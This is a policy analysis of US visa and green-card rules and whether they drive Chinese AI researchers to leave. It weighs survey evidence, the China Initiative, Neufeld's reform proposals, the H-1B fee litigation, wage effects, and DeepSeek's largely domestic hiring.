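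Some restrictionists would accept that loss. Andrew Beck and Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, told City Journal that a country is more than its labour market. Carl thinks immigration of every kind is too high for social cohesion, and Beck argues that American companies should adapt to the people already available. Others who want to reduce skilled immigration point out that early Silicon Valley companies such as Intel grew with almost entirely American staffs, when about one resident in twenty was foreign-born. City Journal replies that those companies had no serious foreign competitors.

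Stay rates cannot settle an argument about cohesion. But neither Beck nor Carl would exclude all top researchers, and elite AI researchers are a tiny fraction of immigrants. A policy aimed only at people like Meta's recruits would hardly change the total number of immigrants, which is what worries Carl. His objection applies more directly to broader changes to the H-1B.

### Did immigration rules make people leave?

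The best-known evidence on motives is a CSET survey of people with AI doctorates, published in 2020. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* reports that a third of the respondents who had left the United States called immigration constraints highly relevant to their decision. The filing does not give the number of leavers who answered, which may have been small because most graduates stay. If there were 30, a third would be ten people, and the share after allowing for sampling error could be anywhere from about 19 to 51 percent.

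A survey of people who left also can't show that immigration constraints caused them to leave unless people who stayed answer similar questions. Those who stayed faced lotteries and green-card queues too. If a third of them would also have called immigration constraints "highly relevant", the constraints would not explain why some left and others stayed. "Highly relevant" could also describe either a lost visa or one worry among several. A better test would compare similar people who won and lost the H-1B lottery, because chance decided which of them got a visa.

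Taken at face value, though, the survey gives a rough idea of what easier rules might achieve. If they had kept a third of the 13 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's group who left, the number remaining would rise from 87 to about 91. The calculation mixes two groups of researchers and assumes that every "highly relevant" constraint was decisive. Even so, it suggests there isn't much room to raise the stay rate among elite researchers. Easier rules might do more for people who never came, but the survey did not cover them.

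### Suspicion at work

Fear of investigation is another reason to leave, even for people whose visa problems are over. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions meant to counter Chinese economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review*, which Simon cites, counted 77 cases, only 19 of which included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property. It found that 88 percent of the defendants were of Chinese ancestry. About a third of the cases had produced convictions by 2021. The department dropped the programme's name in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had fed a perception of bias.

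In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the government. Chinese engineers and researchers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices, or those of friends and colleagues.

Simon reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The increase covers scientists in all fields and overlaps with the pandemic and China's own recruitment drives, so the China Initiative may not explain all of it. Stay rates could also still be high. If 2 percent of a group used to leave each year, a 75 percent increase would raise that to 3.5 percent.

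Many Chinese-born scientists in America are already citizens, so a faster green card would not help them. Hart's point about safety applies to them too.

### Jobs, pay and home

Five or ten years ago, Chinese researchers had few places at home to work on the most advanced AI. Now, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out, they can do that work at Chinese companies and universities without moving halfway around the world or building a career in a second language. Ma likewise describes a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), and includes pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in the pull.

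Family's influence is harder to measure. CSET listed personal considerations, careers and immigration rules among the factors that decide whether foreign graduates stay, and Sun included being near relatives among the reasons researchers join Chinese companies. None of this research estimates how many people left mainly for work, for family or because of American policy, and for many the reasons probably overlap. For example, a year of visa delays may lead an ambitious graduate to consider an offer from Beijing more seriously.

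### Do institutions matter more than headcounts?

Simon thinks the number of researchers is a poor measure of a country's advantage, because skilled people provide one only when its institutions can turn their work into knowledge and products. He credits American universities, investors and companies with doing this unusually well, and says that even researchers who go home leave behind the papers, patents and code they spent years writing in American laboratories. Yang's papers at Carnegie Mellon, written with some of the field's most influential researchers, are an example.

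Simon still wants clearer routes to permanent residence for science graduates and security checks aimed at particular projects instead of nationalities. He argues that broad restrictions would hurt the United States more than China, because American laboratories depend on foreign students and China would respond by building up its own. China's rising share of NeurIPS authors is consistent with that last claim, but it might have risen without any American restrictions. Simon also offers no way to separate what institutions contribute from what talented people would have achieved elsewhere.

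Simon's emphasis on institutions helps explain DeepSeek. He lists weaknesses in China's research system, including exam-driven teaching, paperwork that limits researchers' freedom and poor links between universities and industry. DeepSeek seems to have avoided several of them by hiring young graduates, giving them computing power and letting them choose their projects. If more Chinese companies do the same, Chinese graduates will have less reason to go abroad, regardless of American visa rules.

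## What the proposed visa and green-card changes would do

American visa rules affect how easily a researcher can stay in the United States, though they can't change what a Chinese startup offers its staff. Since early 2025, advocates have proposed two kinds of reform. The administration could make the smaller changes by itself, and most of those would save time and paperwork. The larger change, a much shorter wait for a green card, would take an act of Congress. Meanwhile, the administration has been making the H-1B visa harder to get.

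### Changes the administration could make alone

*Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, the March 2025 filing that Neufeld co-wrote, lists actions its authors thought the executive branch could take under existing law.

| Visa | Rule now | Proposed change | Who could make it | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A | Applicants may have to show that they don't plan to settle | Full dual intent | State Department and Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | People applying at consulates, especially founders |
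| O-1A | Spouses cannot work on their dependent visa | Work permission for spouses | DHS | Researchers who would bring a partner |
| H-1B | Holders who travel usually renew their visa abroad | Renewal inside the country | State Department | People who already have the visa |
| H-1B2, for defence research | The Defense Department uses about 30 of 100 places | Use of all 100 | Defense Department | About 70 more researchers |
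| Green card | Schedule A, the official list of shortage occupations, covers only nurses and physical therapists | Add AI jobs | Labor Department | AI workers with a sponsoring employer |
| Green card | "Special handling" covers only university teachers | Extend it to researchers at companies and laboratories | Labor Department | The same group, if they have exceptional ability |
| Green card | More than 300,000 authorised cards have gone unused | Recapture them | The administration, according to the filing | People in the queue |

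Dual intent is the legal right to hold a temporary visa while planning to settle permanently. The O-1A comes close to offering it, but consular officers have still turned away startup founders who could not show that they meant to go home. A clear rule allowing dual intent would help these founders, but it would not make the visa easier to qualify for. Neufeld himself calls the O-1 inadequate for people of high potential who have yet to prove it, a description that fits many of the new graduates DeepSeek hires.

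Renewing a visa inside the country was normal until 2004, and the State Department ran a trial that ended in April 2024. Without domestic renewal, a researcher who flies to a conference abroad may wait months for a new visa before returning to work. The wait is a nuisance, but probably a minor reason to leave for good. The defence visas matter even less here, since a Chinese national is unlikely to be recruited for American defence research.

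The first two green-card changes concern labour certification, in which an employer must show that no qualified American is available. Schedule A lets employers skip part of this process for listed jobs, and special handling lets them rely on their own competitive search. An AI researcher would need less paperwork to join the green-card queue, but the number of cards would stay the same, so the main effect for a Chinese applicant would be joining the queue sooner.

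Recapture would add green cards, but 300,000 of them would cover fewer than 150,000 workers, because more than half of employment-based cards go to spouses and children. That is less than 15 percent of the million-plus approved petitions. It would be far more than enough for AI researchers if the government could reserve the cards for them. However, it is doubtful that an administration has the power to recapture cards without Congress. Congress ordered the earlier recaptures, in 2000 and 2005, so an administration that acted alone would probably end up in court.

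### More green cards, and choosing by pay

In October 2025 Neufeld went further, proposing that Congress exempt four groups from the green-card caps: people with doctorates in science and engineering, people with job offers above a threshold of perhaps $200,000, people of extraordinary ability, and founders with enough investment. He also wants a points system that would score applicants on factors such as salary, education and language, and government talent scouts to look for prize-winning scientists and mathematics olympiad winners.

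The exemption for doctorates would cover the graduates who already stay most often. Of the international students who graduated between 2012 and 2021, 80 percent of those with doctorates were still in the country in 2023, compared with 43 percent of those with master's degrees and 18 percent of those with bachelor's degrees. The bigger losses are among master's graduates. Neufeld would use a salary threshold to keep the best paid of them, but he opposes giving them all green cards because weak colleges would start selling degrees as a route to residence.

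He also opposes abolishing the per-country limits without adding green cards, the change that would help Chinese and Indian applicants most directly. The Congressional Research Service projected that this would raise the 2030 wait for applicants from most other countries from one year to 37 years in EB-2, the main category for people with advanced degrees.

In *Written Testimony of Jeremy Neufeld*, Neufeld (2026) proposed a narrower version to Congress's Joint Economic Committee in March. He asked for a modest pool of new green cards for the highest-paid qualifying applicants, because he had concluded that pay is harder to fake than credentials. He also proposed conditional green cards for vetted researchers from allied countries, which would leave out Chinese nationals.

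In both documents Neufeld wants to replace the H-1B lottery with a ranking by pay. He and Eckhardt, at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimated how that would change the number of AI workers who get H-1Bs. They identified 1,043 AI workers among the 2024 fiscal year's H-1B recipients, mostly from job titles. They then rebuilt the full applicant pool by repeatedly sampling from the recipients, which works because the lottery had chosen them at random. When they selected from the rebuilt pool by salary instead, the number of AI workers rose to an average of 3,330 over 200 runs.

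The result is plausible, since AI workers on H-1Bs already earned about $150,000 on average, 37 percent more than H-1B holders overall. But the simulation assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. Under a real ranking, banks and consultancies could raise their offers to win visas, which would leave fewer for AI companies. The 3,330 also includes every nationality and many ordinary AI jobs, so far fewer than the roughly 2,300 extra visas would go to Chinese researchers of the kind DeepSeek employs. The count leaves out AI researchers at universities.

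### What the government has done instead

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad, relying on his power to restrict entry to the country (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). Courts have disagreed about whether that power allows him to charge the fee. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a federal judge upheld it in December 2025, but another, in Massachusetts, struck it down on 8 June 2026, ruling that it amounted to a tax that Congress had not authorised. An appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). A judge in California has also thrown out the policies that put the fee into effect, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

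Trump extended the H-1B fee to September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026), although it was still blocked at the time (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

Even while it was in force, this fee did not affect most foreign graduates of American universities, because it did not apply to people who switched from a student visa inside the country. It applied to people recruited from abroad, including by universities. By Neufeld's count, universities and other employers exempt from the visa cap brought in 14,000 researchers with doctorates from abroad between 2017 and 2022, and the fee would probably have kept them out.

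A newer proposal would do the opposite. In August 2026, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the cap. Companies would have to pay it, even for new graduates already in the country, but universities would not, as Brown University (2026) warned its students and staff. The law firm Ogletree Deakins expects that the fee, if adopted, would cover petitions filed in 2027 and face serious legal challenges.

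The Institute for Progress reviewed five analyses of this second fee, which estimated that demand for H-1Bs would fall by between 63 and 91 percent. A fall of more than about 76 percent from the 358,000 registrations of 2025 would leave fewer applicants than visas, so there would be no lottery. A rich AI laboratory might then find it easier to hire the person it wanted, while a startup might be unable to hire her. DHS estimated that 11,051 small businesses would face a "significant economic impact", according to Fortune (2026).

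The wage-weighted lottery is already in use. The National Foundation for American Policy and some immigration lawyers oppose it as unfair to new graduates. It compares each person's pay only with that of others in the same occupation and area, so in Neufeld's example, a mid-career acupuncturist on $68,000 gets better odds than a newly qualified children's surgeon on $260,000. Ranking by actual salary would reverse that order. CSIS's *Practical H-1B Reforms to Serve U.S. Economic Interests* instead proposes separate visas or better lottery odds for entry-level workers, including new science and engineering graduates.

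In August 2025, DHS proposed limiting student stays to four years. Most doctorates take longer, so many students would have to apply for an extension partway through. The following month, Trump ordered the creation of a "Gold Card", which treats a gift to the government of $1 million, or $2 million from an employer, as evidence that someone qualifies for an existing green-card category. An executive order can't add green cards, so Gold Card holders count toward the same caps, and Chinese applicants are still subject to the per-country limit.

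### One graduate's path

A Chinese-born student who finishes an AI doctorate at an American university and joins a startup can enter three H-1B lotteries during her three years of Optional Practical Training (OPT). If her salary puts her at the entry level, her chance in each is 15.29 percent, and her chance of winning at least once is 1 − 0.8471³, or about 39 percent, compared with 65 percent under the old lottery. If her salary were at the top wage level, her chance would be 94 percent. These figures assume the same odds each year and slightly understate her chances, because her American doctorate also qualifies her for the 20,000 reserved visas.

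| Step | Rules in December 2026 | With the administrative changes | With Neufeld's larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work after graduation | Three years of OPT | No change | No change |
| H-1B within three years | 39% at entry level, 94% at top level | No change | Depends on salary; perhaps 80% in a single year for AI workers |
| Travel abroad | May wait months for a new visa | Can renew before leaving | Little need to renew once she has a green card |
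| Green card, EB-2 (advanced degree) | Projected wait of 18 years in 2020, 51 by 2030 | Less paperwork, much the same queue | No cap for her degree, so only processing time |
| Green card, EB-1 (extraordinary ability and similar) | Projected wait of 5 years in 2020, 15 by 2030 | Much the same queue | No cap |

The 80 percent figure comes from the Economic Innovation Group's simulation. If about a quarter of applicants won the 2024 lottery, tripling the number of AI winners would mean choosing about four in five AI applicants. The green-card waits are projections from March 2020. The true waits may be shorter because the pandemic later made extra green cards temporarily available to workers.

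A foreign researcher could avoid the H-1B lottery by working at a university or, if her papers are good enough, by getting an O-1A visa. If she won an H-1B, yearly renewals would let her stay while she waited for a green card, but the wait would make it harder to change jobs or start a company. Among foreign-born PhDs, 7 percent work in research roles at startups, compared with 16 percent of those born in America.

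Neufeld cites a finding by the economist Pooja Khosla that each extra year of waiting lowers the share of new PhDs who stay by more than five percentage points. The effect can't be that large across the whole queue, because at that rate an 18-year wait would have driven out nearly every Chinese graduate, and more than four in five stayed. Neufeld acknowledges that the effect may level off at long waits. If it does, cutting a 30-year wait to 20 years would persuade few additional graduates to stay, though eliminating the wait might persuade many more.

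### The researcher who never left China

The proposed changes would not affect a researcher who earned two degrees at Chinese universities and joined DeepSeek straight after graduating, because he has no US visa to renew and is not waiting for a green card. Most of DeepSeek's researchers are in this position. Easier visas could have kept at most 9 to 24 percent of DeepSeek's researchers in the United States, depending on how short a stay in the country is counted.

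Better prospects in the United States might have drawn him there when he was younger. Neufeld cites a study by the economists Takao Kato and Chad Sparber. After the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, the average SAT score of prospective foreign undergraduates from the affected countries dropped by 10 to 20 points, mainly because fewer high scorers applied. So visa rules can deter able people before they arrive, although 20 points is a small change on the SAT.

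Only the proposals for active recruitment would apply to an engineer working in Hangzhou. The filing's version is called "Project Paperclip 2.0", after the programme that brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. Neufeld's testimony proposes recruiting through an Office of Talent Assessment, which would identify and vet outstanding foreign scientists and have 80 green cards a year for them, with more for their families. Eighty well-chosen people could matter a great deal in a field where DeepSeek's first five papers had 223 authors, but the 80 would come from every country and every field critical to defence.

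The comparison with Paperclip is also weaker than it sounds, because the Germans came from a defeated and occupied country. DeepSeek's engineers have good pay, interesting work and families nearby, and Beijing could try to stop them from leaving. China is competing for the same people, with a visa that lets science and technology graduates move there without a job offer.

### Theft and pressure

A stronger security argument than The Federalist's suspicion of theft is that an honest researcher with parents in China may come under pressure years after passing every check. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the information such a researcher could reveal becomes more valuable as American laboratories pull ahead.

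Restricting the H-1B would be a clumsy way to protect sensitive work. Chinese-born green-card holders and citizens also have parents in China, and an employer can limit access to its most sensitive work whatever visa its staff hold. When the government sends a graduate home, she also takes everything she has learned with her. This last argument is more convincing for students than for the staff of leading laboratories, who know things that no university teaches.

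The one policy that could reach DeepSeek's own engineers probably carries the greatest risk. Recruiting from a Chinese laboratory for defence work would mean trusting people with recent ties to a rival, and vetting them would be hard without records from China. Neufeld wants the intelligence agencies to vet everyone targeted for recruitment. His separate scheme for defence projects, which he takes from the House committee on competition with China, avoids the problem by admitting only people from allied countries.

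### Wages

The labour-market objection is better supported by data. American Compass' *Fix the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) cites the Harvard economist George Borjas, who finds that H-1B workers earn 16 percent less than comparable Americans, which saves an employer nearly $100,000 over six years. Only 9.4 percent of H-1B workers change jobs in a year, compared with 20 to 25 percent of similar American workers. Workers who depend on their employer for the right to stay are in a weak position to ask for higher pay.

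*The H-1B visa program is important but broken*, published by the Economic Policy Institute and written by a co-author of a study of underpaid H-1B workers, argues that better rules and enforcement would fix the underpayment and that the $100,000 fee will not.

Borjas's average covers the whole programme, including the outsourcing companies that use it heavily, so it may not hold for AI researchers. Neufeld and his co-authors argue that research computing has a genuine shortage of workers. Between 2015 and 2019 the number of computer research scientists grew by 73 percent and their average pay by 27 percent, four times the national rate of pay growth. A critic could answer that rising pay attracts more Americans into the field, and that extra immigrants would slow the rise. Both may be true, in which case AI companies would gain partly at the expense of American researchers' pay.

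The objection is weaker against some reforms than others. Ranking by salary would exclude the lowest-paid workers first, and a quick green card would free people to change employers. The Center for Immigration Studies, which wants less immigration, supported the wage-weighted lottery in *DHS Proposes Reform to H-1B Selection Process*, partly because it expected less downward pressure on American wages. The Center disagrees with Neufeld more about how many people to admit than about how to choose them.

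### Is China too big to drain?

Before DeepSeek became famous, the economics writer Noah Smith doubted that taking in Chinese talent could hold China back. He argued that China is too large for emigration to drain its talent, and that emigrants share what they know with people at home. He favoured more skilled immigration anyway.

China's growing share of authors at the NeurIPS conference supports his point about the size of China's talent pool. The return of Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, shows that researchers can also take knowledge home with them. If Yang had stayed in the United States, China might have had one fewer leading AI company, but it would still have had DeepSeek. An American laboratory would have gained a very good researcher whether or not China could replace him.
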